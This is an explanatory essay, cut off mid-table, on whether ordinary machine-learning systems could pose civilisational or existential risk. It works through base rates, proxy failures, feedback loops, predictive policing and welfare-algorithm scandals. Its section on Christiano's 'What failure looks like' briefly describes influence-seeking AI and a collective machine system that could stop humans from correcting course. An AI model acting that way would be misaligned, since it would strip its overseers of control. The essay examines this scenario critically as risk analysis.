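# Could everyday machine learning become a civilisational risk? The arguments on both sides

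## What the question is and how data-driven decisions are made

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which software works out its rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Banks use it to score loan applicants, social networks to order what each user sees, welfare agencies to pick out suspicious claims, trading firms to buy and sell shares, and armies to suggest targets. Much of the public worry about artificial intelligence (AI) is about a future machine at least as capable as a person, which its makers can no longer control. A smaller body of writing asks whether ordinary systems like these could help to bring down civilisation, or permanently damage it, even if no such machine is ever built. Some writers think they could, while others accept that the systems do harm but regard it as local and correctable.

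"Everyday machine learning" refers to systems that learn patterns from data and that organisations use in routine decisions. In a data-driven decision, a score, ranking or forecast computed from data determines or influences the outcome. Much of the dispute depends on the details of how such decisions work.

### From records to action

For example, a welfare agency that wants to find fraudulent benefit claims might start with several years of old claims. Each record has facts about the claimant (age, address, earnings, how often the details changed) and a label for whether investigators found fraud. The labels are already an imperfect record of actual fraud, since investigators can only label the fraud they looked for and found.

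Next the agency's engineers fit a model to the records. A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, and training means changing those numbers until the formula's output agrees with the labels as often as possible. Neil Lawrence, then a professor of machine learning at the University of Sheffield, compared this to an early pinball machine in a 2016 public talk, *What Kind of AI have we Created?*. The ball's starting position is the input, the hole it lands in is the decision, and learning consists of moving the pins until the balls land in the right holes. Real models have a great many adjustable numbers, and Lawrence's example, a face-recognition system from 2014, had more than 120 million. Even after millions of balls, there are routes through the machine that no ball has taken, and a new case that follows one of them can lead to an odd decision.

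The trained model then gives each new claim a score, say 0.83. The agency can mainly use these scores to rank claims, with the most suspicious-looking at the top. Unless somebody has compared past scores with what later turned out to be true, a score of 0.83 may not mean an 83% chance that the claimant is cheating.

Someone must then choose a threshold, the score above which a claim is flagged, because the model doesn't supply one. The choice should depend on how bad a missed fraud is compared with a wrongful accusation, but in practice it may depend on how many investigators the agency employs.

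The last step is acting on the flag, which might mean sending a file to an investigator, sending a letter, or stopping the payments that same afternoon. These actions have very different consequences, even though the statistics behind them are identical.

A weakness throughout this sequence is that a model takes account only of the information it receives. *Living Together* (Lawrence, 2017) describes such systems as brittle because they lack the wider context a person would bring, and so fail in unfamiliar circumstances. For example, a fraud model may register that a claimant missed two deadlines, but if nobody recorded that she was in hospital, the score cannot reflect that.

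### How many of the flagged claims are innocent

Suppose, using invented figures, that the agency scores 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 (1%) are fraudulent and 99,000 are honest. The model is fairly good, and at the chosen threshold it flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and only 5% of the honest ones.

The agency then flags 800 fraudulent claims and misses 200. It also flags 5% of the 99,000 honest claims, which is 4,950. So 86% of the 5,750 flagged claims are honest.

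Nothing has malfunctioned here. The honest group is 99 times larger than the fraudulent one, so a small error rate in the honest group produces more flags than a high success rate in the other. Statisticians refer to the underlying frequency of the thing sought as the base rate, and overlooking it is one of the commonest mistakes in reading a score. In general, if *p* is the share of claims that are fraudulent, *s* the share of frauds that the system flags, and *f* the share of honest claims that it flags, then

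share of flagged claims that are fraudulent = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With the figures above, that comes to 0.008 / 0.0575, or about 14%. For even half of the flagged claimants to be guilty, the agency would have to cut the error rate among honest claims from 5% to about 0.8%.

It could raise the threshold, but it would then miss more fraud. Or it could use the same system on a group in which fraud is more common. The table shows an example of each.

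| Situation | Frauds flagged | Honest claims flagged | Innocent share of flags | Frauds missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% fraud, original threshold | 800 | 4,950 | 86% | 200 |
| 1% fraud, stricter threshold (flags 50% of frauds, 1% of honest claims) | 500 | 990 | 66% | 500 |
| 10% fraud, original threshold | 8,000 | 4,500 | 36% | 2,000 |

The overall accuracy figure does not show whether the system is useful. In the original situation, the system classifies 94,850 of the 100,000 claims correctly, but one that never flagged anybody would classify 99,000 correctly.

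Whether this is an injustice depends on what happens after a file is flagged. If an investigator spends twenty minutes on the file and closes it, 4,950 people never learn that they were flagged, and the agency has narrowed its search from 100,000 files to 5,750. If a flag stops payments, 4,950 honest households lose their income. There are also cases in between, where a person formally decides but tends to follow the machine even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

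The same sequence occurs outside welfare offices, though some of the steps can be hard to see. A social network scores posts by how likely a user is to react, and the threshold is in effect the point where the user stops scrolling. A trading program forecasts a price and sends an order if the expected gain exceeds the cost, with no person in between. A military system may score people or buildings and pass a list to an officer. These cases differ enormously in how fast the action follows the score, how many people one model covers, and how easily anyone can undo the result. Arguments about catastrophe mostly concern these differences and rarely concern how clever the model is.

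### What would count as a catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper. It means a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could otherwise have become. Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, uses much the same idea in *The Precipice* (2020), where an existential catastrophe is an irreversible loss of humanity's potential. This could happen through extinction or through a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow.

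This definition is very demanding. On Ord's account, a disaster that killed most people would not meet it if the survivors eventually recovered and took up science and technology again. Ord has said that climate change might be a human catastrophe of unprecedented scale without being an existential one. He still lists it as an existential risk because he thinks it is hard to rule out that it could lead to humanity's permanent failure.

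"Civilisational risk" can mean the risk of a worldwide collapse of the institutions and infrastructure on which modern life depends (power grids, payment systems, food distribution, working governments), whether or not recovery is possible. It includes a disaster that kills billions but from which the survivors' descendants recover after a few centuries. Some civilisational collapses would also be existential catastrophes, because nobody would ever rebuild. How many is an open question, and a writer who treats "collapse" and "existential" as interchangeable has assumed an answer to it.

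The remaining term is "existential risk factor", which Ord borrowed from public health. Researchers who study the global burden of disease divide ill health by cause, such as cancer or heart disease. They also ask how much ill health there would be if nobody smoked, because smoking contributes to several diseases without being one itself. Similarly, an existential risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or harder to respond to, without being one.

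Ord's example is war between great powers. Such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people without being an existential catastrophe, because the world could still recover. But states that are at war, or afraid of it, build weapons they otherwise wouldn't and stop cooperating on everything else. Ord suggests asking how far the total existential risk would fall if there were no great-power war for the rest of the century. He estimates the total at 1 in 6 and thinks that removing great-power war might reduce it by as much as a tenth, or about 1.7 percentage points. In his view, that could exceed the contribution of all natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

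Those numbers are judgements, not measurements, and a similar figure for fraud scores or news feeds would be even less certain. The contributions of different factors can also add up to more than the whole because they overlap, just as smoking and asbestos can both be responsible for the same lung cancer. But the method does show how something can matter a great deal to humanity's survival without directly killing anyone. Anyone who makes such an argument should estimate, however roughly, how much difference that factor makes.

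### Three claims that people often confuse

With these terms in place, "everyday machine learning is a civilisational risk" turns out to be at least three different claims.

The boldest claim is that everyday systems could cause a catastrophe directly. Anyone who holds this view has to describe a chain of events from ordinary scores and rankings to worldwide collapse or worse, in which every step is plausible. The chain can't depend on a separate disaster to cause the collapse.

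A more modest claim is that everyday systems are a risk factor. They might make governments less competent, or the public less willing to believe a true warning, and so raise the chance that a pandemic or a war goes as badly as it can. Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen have argued along these lines. The accumulative hypothesis is similar, and holds that many smaller AI-caused harms weaken society until a further shock causes its collapse. The risk-factor claim can be true even if no single system ever does anything dramatic, which makes it hard to refute. That is a weakness as well as a strength. Almost anything that makes governments worse adds to the risk to some degree, so the useful dispute is over how much everyday systems add.

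Another claim is that everyday systems do serious harm, and that this is reason enough to act even if they could never cause civilisation to collapse. The 4,950 honest claimants in the example are wronged if their payments stop.

Evidence is easiest to get for the claim about harm, because auditors, courts and journalists can examine particular systems and the people they affected. One can't conclude from thousands of false fraud accusations that civilisation is in danger, or from civilisation's survival that nothing much is wrong. The accusations could be a risk factor if, for instance, they destroyed enough trust in the state to weaken its response to a later emergency, but showing this would take evidence beyond the number of false accusations.

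Some cases are hard to classify. If a warning system's misreading helped to start a nuclear war, one could say that machine learning caused the catastrophe, or that it raised the risk of a catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons. Either description seems fine to me, but an argument can't count the same war under both.

### Where the question came from

The idea that unintelligent machines might be the ones to fear arose in reaction to warnings about machines that would outwit humanity. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk were giving these warnings in late 2014 and early 2015, just after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had set out the worry in academic detail.

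J. Mark Bishop, of Goldsmiths, University of London, replied to Hawking in a March 2015 essay that he later expanded into a book chapter. He disagreed with Hawking in part, because he saw strong grounds for thinking that computers will never reproduce all of human cognition. But he agreed that machines might threaten humanity's existence, even with that limitation.

Lawrence (2015) published his own answer, *Beware the Rise of the Digital Oligarchy*, in the same month. He reported that most of his colleagues thought sentient machines lay beyond the horizon of current research, and that he worried less about machines than about people with privileged access to data. He compared the large data companies to the Bank of St George in medieval Genoa, which grew so rich on its clients' deposits that it came to govern territory on the republic's behalf. Columbus, a client of the bank, owned his money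 and could withdraw it, but Lawrence complained that people who had left years of data with an internet company had no right to have it deleted.

He also wrote a long, rather exasperated review of *Superintelligence*. He objected that Bostrom never defines intelligence, and that the book's dangerous machines combine vast ability with the blind pursuit of one simple goal. Lawrence found that combination incoherent, since handling conflicting goals under uncertainty is a large part of intelligence. His claim that machines needn't surpass people in intelligence to have a large effect on society is more useful for the present question. With enough data, he argued, quite simple methods might already predict people's behaviour better than the people themselves could.

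He called such machines "System Zero", a name that dates from a 2015 workshop talk in Montreal, as he recalls in *Caught by Surprise Retrospective*. The 2017 paper gives the full argument. The argument starts from the embodiment factor, his term for how much an entity can compute divided by how much it can communicate. A desktop computer performs about 10 billion operations a second and can send about a billion bits a second, a ratio of roughly 10. For a human brain he uses a rough estimate of 10^18 operations a second, against about 100 bits a second of speech or reading, which gives a ratio of about 10^16. People therefore think far more than they can tell each other. They compensate by building mental models of one another, and what they keep to themselves gives them some freedom of action.

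Computers don't need such models. They can record what millions of people do, run experiments on them, and keep whatever produces more clicks. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Lawrence places System Zero underneath both. Although no one planned this, System Zero gives people more of what they choose when they aren't reflecting, such as agreeable friends and news that confirms what they already believed. Lawrence describes it as "fully aligned with what we want, but not what we aspire to."

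Lawrence mentions the fear that a sentient machine with the wrong goals could bring about the death of the species, and replies that sentience isn't required for that. But the mechanism he describes leads to weaker autonomy and to communities where false news goes unquestioned, not to extinction. Of the three claims, the paper makes a case for harm and perhaps for a risk factor, but only asserts the direct route. Lawrence is also fairly hopeful, and calls the problems "addressable" through wider public understanding of privacy, better knowledge of human biases, and machines that can explain their decisions in human terms. He describes that last remedy as giving machines a sentient aspect, which is odd given his main conclusion.

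Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath, made a related point to British parliamentarians in July 2018. She argued that AI is best seen as a gradual change rather than a step change, and suggested that people expect a sudden break because AI challenges their sense of who they are. Her example was the board game Go. Programs had improved so steadily that one could predict within a few months when they would beat the best humans, yet the result still came as a surprise. She accepted that several gradual changes can interact to produce what is in effect a sudden one. Later arguments about accumulating harm depend on this possibility.

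Bryson also said that nobody can opt out of prediction. The better the model, the less data it needs about any one person, so someone who withholds data still gets a score. She added that AI was "already producing existential threats, like the break up of the EU and NATO." Those aren't existential or even civilisational threats by the definitions above, since Europe without NATO would still have power stations and governments. But the break-up of an alliance could well make great-power war more likely, in which case Bryson was describing a risk factor. She didn't explain how AI was producing the break-up, so the remark is better taken as an early statement of the worry than as evidence for it.

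### Without assuming human-level machines

The technology has changed a good deal since those pieces appeared. Looking back on the 2015 workshop, Lawrence admitted that he was surprised by how far the purely data-driven approach could go. He doubted that anyone on the panel would have predicted even GPT-2, a text-generating model from 2019 that is primitive by current standards. As of 2026, many decision pipelines include general language models, which can read forms, summarise case files or produce the score itself. The strongest systems also carry out long tasks on their own, with access to other computers, which raises separate dangers.

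We can set those dangers aside and ask what follows without them. Whether a system counts as everyday machine learning depends on how it is used, not on its type. A language model that reads benefit claims and returns a fraud score is everyday machine learning, and the base-rate arithmetic applies to it as it would to a points table on paper. The same model raises other questions if it works for days on a company's network and chooses its own next steps. A rough test for any proposed route to catastrophe is whether the argument still holds if the model is replaced with one that can make only one kind of prediction.

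## Proxies and feedback loops

A model learns to predict its label, but the label, like the welfare agency's record of caught fraud, is seldom exactly what people care about. Almost every everyday system has a proxy, a measurable quantity that it optimises in place of the real goal. Social networks, for example, tend to optimise clicks and viewing time instead of what their users would value on reflection. Whether proxies could endanger a whole society depends on how far they can diverge from the real goal and whether people can still notice and correct the divergence.

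Economists call the basic problem Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. In the popular version, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

How badly a proxy fails depends on whether people can manipulate it. Suppose a score equals the true value plus random error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. The cases with the highest scores will on average be only half as far above the norm as their scores suggest, because luck put some of them there. Selecting on the score is wasteful, but higher scores still mean higher true values on average. The problem is worse when people can raise the score without raising the true value. A school whose funding depends on exam results can drill its pupils on past papers,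 and it will if that's easier than teaching them well. Beyond some point, pushing harder to raise the score may add nothing to the true value, or even reduce it.

### Health cost in place of health need

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places on these programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to decide who might need them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used.

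A large academic hospital gave the researchers unusually good access, supplying the scores, the underlying data and the patients' later health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The software used a year of insurance claims (diagnoses, procedures, medicines, costs, age and sex, but not race) to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors for consideration.

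The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions (4.8 against 3.8). Black patients generated about $1,801 a year less in costs than White patients with the same number of conditions, so a score that predicted spending accurately understated their need relative to White patients'. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers linked to poverty, such as transport and time off work, and to mistrust and discrimination in care. When they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin, the Black share of automatic enrolments rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

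They also trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| What the model predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
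| Chronic conditions that flared up | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

An engineer who checked only overall accuracy could have defended any of the three, but the choice nearly doubled the number of Black patients at the top of the list.

Doctors' judgement did little to correct the problem. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the share 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

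Strictly speaking, this is a case of a bad label rather than drift, because nobody was gaming the score and the gap between cost and need existed before the software did. The problem was also fixable. The manufacturer confirmed the bias by repeating the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. A new label that combined health with cost then reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. This result came from a trial on the company's data, and at publication an improved version of the product was still only planned.

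New York's regulators told the maker, Optum, to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Later researchers have looked for ways to catch the same mistake with less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a tool that its developers say can identify the less biased label using a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same hospital problem to examine which facts about a patient a model should use when its label is skewed. In a June 2026 podcast episode, *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, the health-policy organisation KFF interviewed Obermeyer about the industry's progress.

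American hospital billing may be a real example of drift. Hospitals can charge more for patients with additional diagnoses, and software can now search doctors' notes and test results for diagnoses that a busy clerk would miss. *AI Battle Between Insurers and Hospitals Jacked Up Patient Prices*, in Common Dreams, reported a Blue Cross Blue Shield Association analysis which found that hospitals billed 37% of inpatient stays as medically complex in early 2023 and 40% by late 2025. The association estimated that this cost its insurance plans an extra $942 million over two years. It found no matching change in care. For instance, hospitals recorded more anaemia after major bowel surgery but did not give more transfusions.

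The association represents the companies that pay these bills, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Software that found real but mild anaemia that nobody had recorded before would produce the same pattern. But if the association is right, the fix in the Obermeyer case has a weakness, because counts of recorded conditions are a good label only while hospitals have no reason to inflate them.

### Models that change what they predict

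In the billing example, people respond to a payment rule. They can also respond to a model's output, and their response changes the data the model later learns from. This is called a feedback loop, and it may amplify a change or dampen it.

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out the conditions under which such a loop stabilises. They call a prediction performative if acting on it alters the outcome. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

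Their simplest illustration uses a biased coin, but it also works with loans. Suppose a bank lends to two equally large groups, and that if it treated everyone alike, 70% of group A and 30% of group B would default. (These figures are invented.) For every percentage point by which the bank's forecast for group A exceeds 50%, more expensive loans add a quarter of a point to that group's default rate. For every point by which its forecast for group B falls below 50%, cheaper loans cut that group's rate by a quarter of a point. The bank starts by predicting 50% for everyone and retrains its model on the results after each round.

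| Round | Forecast for group A | Defaults in group A after lending on that forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | 75% |
| 3 | 75% | 76.25% |
| 4 | 76.25% | 76.6% |
| Eventually | 76.7% | 76.7% |

Perdomo and colleagues call the end point performatively stable, meaning that retraining on the data the model has produced returns the same model. The bank's forecasts now match outcomes exactly, so an auditor who compared the two would find nothing wrong, even though 6.7 percentage points of group A's default rate exist only because of the bank's own prices.

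A stable model also doesn't necessarily have the smallest error. In this example, the bank could reduce its average squared error from about 0.179 to 0.170 by forecasting 90% for group A, even though only 80% would then default. The forecast would be too high, but it would widen the gap between the groups' default rates and so make individual borrowers easier to predict. A system that minimised its error on the people it affects would sometimes do so by making them more predictable.

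Two of the three quantities in the general result are θ, the model's adjustable numbers, and *D*(θ), the data that the population produces when decisions follow that model.

- The sensitivity, ε, limits how strongly the data respond to the model. For any two models θ and θ′, the distance between *D*(θ) and *D*(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. The distance between two sets of data here is the "earth mover's distance", the least work it takes to reshape one pile of data into the other.
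- The strong convexity, γ, is a minimum for how sharply the loss (the penalty for errors) curves upwards as the model moves away from its best setting. If γ is large, the data pin the model down firmly.
- The smoothness constant, β, is a maximum for how fast the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change a little. If β is small, slightly different data can't pull the model hard in a new direction.

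Repeated retraining settles on a single stable model, wherever it starts, if

ε < γ/β.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two candidate models by at most εβ/γ. If that number is below 1, each correction is smaller than the last and the model settles. People can still react to the model under this condition, but their reaction must be weak compared with how firmly the data determine the next model.

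If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is always 0 if the model predicts at least one half and always 1 if it predicts less, so the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A navigation app could do something similar if every driver obeyed it, because announcing a clear road would fill it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that retraining is not guaranteed to settle if any one of the theorem's assumptions fails, including the assumption that people respond gradually. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), abrupt responses are common when decision-makers act on a threshold, and there may then be no stable model. Most of the systems in the previous section use thresholds.

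A model that fails to settle isn't necessarily dangerous. Flipping between two settings is a nuisance, and often a very visible one, whereas the bank's harmful loop was stable. The theory also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same population, whether in the first year or the thirtieth, which limits its use for claims about slow decline. If years of bad lending leave a district poorer in a way that better lending wouldn't reverse, the theory doesn't account for that damage. In practice, decision-makers seldom know how the population will respond, so a bank can't simply look up ε before it starts.

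### Two districts with the same amount of crime

A feedback loop can also mislead its operators when the population doesn't react, because the system controls which parts of the population it observes. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) examined software that sends police to places with many recorded crimes. Officers record crime mostly where they go, and those records guide the next patrols.

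In a simple example, two districts have identical crime, and an officer who visits either has a 10% chance of discovering an incident. By chance, the old records hold 11 incidents in district A and 9 in district B. Each morning the software picks one district to patrol at random, with probability proportional to its recorded incidents, so A has a 55% chance of the first patrol. If the officer finds a crime there, A's total rises to 12 out of 21, and its chance of the next patrol rises to 57%. A discovery in B would have lowered A's chance to 52%.

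Mathematicians describe this process with a Pólya urn, in which someone draws a coloured ball, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. In the long run, the share of patrols settles at a random level. With these records, A's final share follows a bell-like curve (a beta distribution with parameters 11 and 9) that averages 55%, and it typically lies within 11 points of that. B has a 32% chance of ending up with most of the patrols, despite its shorter record. If the old records held 1,100 and 900 incidents, A's share would very probably stay within about two points of 55%.

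When two districts have equal crime, the software never detects that they are equal, however long it runs. Choosing the officer's district by a fair coin toss would reveal it. Patrols don't all end up in one district, though people sometimes assume they do.

A true runaway requires a difference in crime, but any difference is enough. If a visit to A finds crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time, B's share of patrols eventually approaches 100%. This can take a very long time. If the two areas start with equal records, B's records grow by roughly the same factor as A's raised to the power 1.1, so B's share wouldn't reach 90% until A's records had multiplied about 3.5 billion times. The shift is faster when the difference in crime is larger or old records are discarded sooner. In simulations based on estimated drug use in Oakland, California, Ensign and colleagues compared the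 two areas with the most recorded incidents. Deploying patrols in proportion to estimated crime would have sent 56.7% of them to the busier area. In their urn model, which gradually discarded old records, almost all patrols went there within 1,000 simulated days.

The correction is simple. When an officer discovers a crime, the software keeps the record only with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. Suppose A gets 90% of the patrols and B gets 10%. The chance on any day of adding a record is then

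- for A, 0.9 × 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.009
- for B, 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.009.

The extra discarded records cancel out the extra patrols in A for any split. New records arrive equally from both districts, so the original imbalance of 11 to 9 matters less and less. After 980 new records, the expected totals are 501 and 499. If the districts' crime rates differ, the records converge to the true ratio.

The paper also tests the method on PredPol, a commercial system, by filtering the data it received without changing the software. Over 300 simulated years, PredPol's forecasts varied wildly from run to run without the filter but stayed around the correct ratio with it, though with a good deal of noise. Adding reports from residents, which don't depend on where officers go, reduced the error in the uncorrected urn model but didn't remove it.

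These results come from simulations and proofs, not measurements from a working police force. They also assume that officers and residents record crime at its true rate in both places, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their repair might not work otherwise. Real patrols might also deter crime, which would partly correct the loop.

Language models that learn from machine-written text face a related problem. If a phrase appears in 1 of every 1,000 sentences that a model writes, and the next model learns only from 1,000 of those sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase. In that case, neither the next model nor any later model in the chain has an example to learn from, unless the phrase comes back from outside. Fresh human writing can bring it back, and so plays the same role here as residents' reports do for the police. This example shows how rare material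 can disappear, but it doesn't establish a rate for real models, whose developers use far larger and more mixed collections of text.

### A society steered by what it can measure

Each of these failures involves one system with one purpose. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that a similar failure could happen to a whole society. Only the first part of the post could describe everyday systems, because the second concerns machines that seek influence for themselves.

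Christiano argues that trial and error suits goals that people can measure over a short period. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is much harder, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects it to widen the existing gap between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, or between reported satisfaction and a good life.

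Next, the proxies stop tracking what they were meant to measure. Companies increasingly seek profit by manipulating customers and regulators, and police forces make the public feel safer by hiding their failures. For a while people notice and improve the measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to fix by reasoning, so the fixes also depend on trial and error against some simple target. A state that slows down falls behind its rivals. There may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, and in the end humanity loses "any real ability to influence our society's trajectory."

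The first steps don't require advanced machines. Recommender systems and advertising software already optimise short-term measurements, and the billing dispute suggests that software can help make a measure less faithful to its purpose. Proxies also diverged from what they were meant to measure when companies and ministries kept records on paper.

The later steps of Christiano's argument do require something stronger, which is that human reasoning becomes weaker and weaker compared with reasoning that machines have learned by trial and error. A fraud score or a news ranking doesn't compete with human reasoning in general, however much damage it does. The claim that people couldn't reverse course depends on the same assumption. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained it by imagining people who have delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion employees, which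 makes "some collective system much more powerful than humans." That system could then stop anyone who tried to undo the change.

In the comments on the post, he agreed that the first part was "misleading" in one sense. He expected potentially catastrophic AI to arrive only shortly before technology began to accelerate extremely rapidly, so the period he had described might seem quite brief to an onlooker. He also wrote that, in his median expectation, people solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

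Carl Shulman, who also writes about the long-term risks of AI, doubted that society could stay in the in-between state. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, he replied, they would use it to make better-aligned AI and to undo things like Facebook's maximisation of clicks. If they could no longer undo such things, they would go on to lose nearly all control of the future. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* raises the more basic question of whether the scenario is likely enough to be worth worrying about, though its author considers none of the objections decisive. In the post's reconstruction, the argument depends on society optimising easy measures well past the point where they still track what people want. A few examples of bad proxies can't show that optimisation would go that far.

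The argument about competition requires some measures to stay accurate. If states that slow down fall behind militarily, the states that don't slow down must still be able to measure military strength, because an army that was strong only according to its metrics would lose. So the proxies for power would have to stay fairly accurate while the proxies for citizens' welfare failed. That is coherent, and some dictatorships have looked rather like it, but it is narrower than a general failure of measurement.

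Everyday systems could produce Christiano's ending without superior machine reasoning only if something else prevented people from correcting them. The health-cost case suggests that a lack of independent data, or of access to it, might do so. If spending had been the only record of patients' health, the algorithm would have looked fair. Obermeyer and colleagues could expose the faulty proxy only because the hospital also held blood tests and diagnoses that didn't depend on the score, and because it let outsiders see them.

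## The same error repeated across a population

A clerk who misunderstands a rule harms the people whose cases she handles, but other clerks may well apply the rule correctly. When an agency writes the same misunderstanding into its software, the error applies to everyone the agency deals with. Courts and official inquiries have documented three such failures in detail, in Australia, Arkansas and the Netherlands, though only the Dutch one involved machine learning.

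### Three governments and their software

People on benefits in Australia reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held a figure for a longer period, often the whole year. The Robodebt scheme's software spread the tax figure evenly across the fortnights and treated the average as what the person had earned in each one. Someone might have earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and correctly reported no earnings during her 13 fortnights on benefits. Her tax record would show A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$1,000 every time she claimed. Officials had long treated such a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to prove the average wrong, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

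The scheme began as a pilot in 2015 and ran at full scale from 2016 to November 2019. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), the Federal Court judgment that approved a class-action settlement, Justice Bernard Murphy recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A test case ended the practice when the government conceded that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that government lawyers had warned of the legal problem in 2014, before the pilot.

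The software in Arkansas was closer to a model, though it didn't learn either. Until January 2016, nurses used their own judgement to decide how many hours of help at home a disabled person should get each week from Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. After that, a nurse filled in a long questionnaire, and a formula used some of the answers to sort the person into one of about two dozen groups, which largely determined the hours. Researchers had built these groups from records of how much care different kinds of patients used, so the formula came from data, but nobody in Arkansas retrained it.

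Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented the recipients, said that nearly half of the roughly 8,000 people on the programme lost hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had hers cut from 56 a week to 32. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld an order that protected the people who had sued, and in May 2018 a lower court struck down the rule because the state hadn't given the public proper notice of the change. The litigation also exposed coding mistakes, including one in the handling of cerebral palsy that gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours.

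From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a learned model to score applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to contain errors, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores by hand. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and ruled this unlawful and discriminatory. Families were ruined at the next step, because parents who couldn't account for a small part of their childcare costs often had to repay the benefit for the whole year, which could mean tens of thousands of euros. If officials decided that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, they also refused a normal repayment plan.

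The Dutch government has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. A parliamentary inquiry, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), blamed ministers, officials, the parliament that wrote the law and the judges who upheld it for years. An ombudsman, journalists and a few members of parliament kept pressing the matter until the highest administrative court abandoned its all-or-nothing reading of the law in October 2019. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

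Robodebt used income averaging, not AI, but it is still relevant because the damage came from applying one faulty method to everybody and demanding money as soon as it produced a mismatch. An agency could do both with a learned model. The case may also be a warning about models that are harder to understand, because income averaging took more than three years to stop even though a journalist could explain it in a sentence.

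The Dutch case is only slightly better evidence about learned models. The compensation scheme covers benefit years from 2005 onwards, so the harsh recoveries started long before the model did. In one of the best-known episodes, officials investigated about 300 families because they used the same childcare agency, without using machine learning. If the authority had picked files at random, the same law would still have ruined families, although probably fewer of them would have been foreign nationals.

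None of these failures threatened civilisation, or even the state concerned. Two months after the Dutch cabinet resigned, the country held an ordinary election. To do damage on a larger scale, an error would have to appear in many institutions at about the same time. The likelihood of that depends on how similar their models are.

### Ten employers with one model

Someone rejected by one employer can normally try another, which is valuable if employers make their mistakes independently. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model, they reject the same people, and one good applicant in five is rejected everywhere. Each employer's error rate is 20% in both situations, so an employer that audited only its own hiring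 couldn't tell which situation it was in.

When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models, their errors coincide. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a region that plants a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. The obvious worry is that a shared model works well in normal times and fails everywhere when conditions change. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, shows theoretically that sharing a model can do harm even without such a change, and even if the shared model is more accurate than the alternatives.

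An example with invented figures shows how. Two firms hire one person each, in random order, and one outstanding candidate is available. A firm's own model ranks her first 70% of the time, and a vendor's model ranks her first 85% of the time. Otherwise, the model ranks her last. The table shows one firm's chance of hiring her.

| | The other firm uses its own model | The other firm uses the vendor's model |
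|---|---|---|
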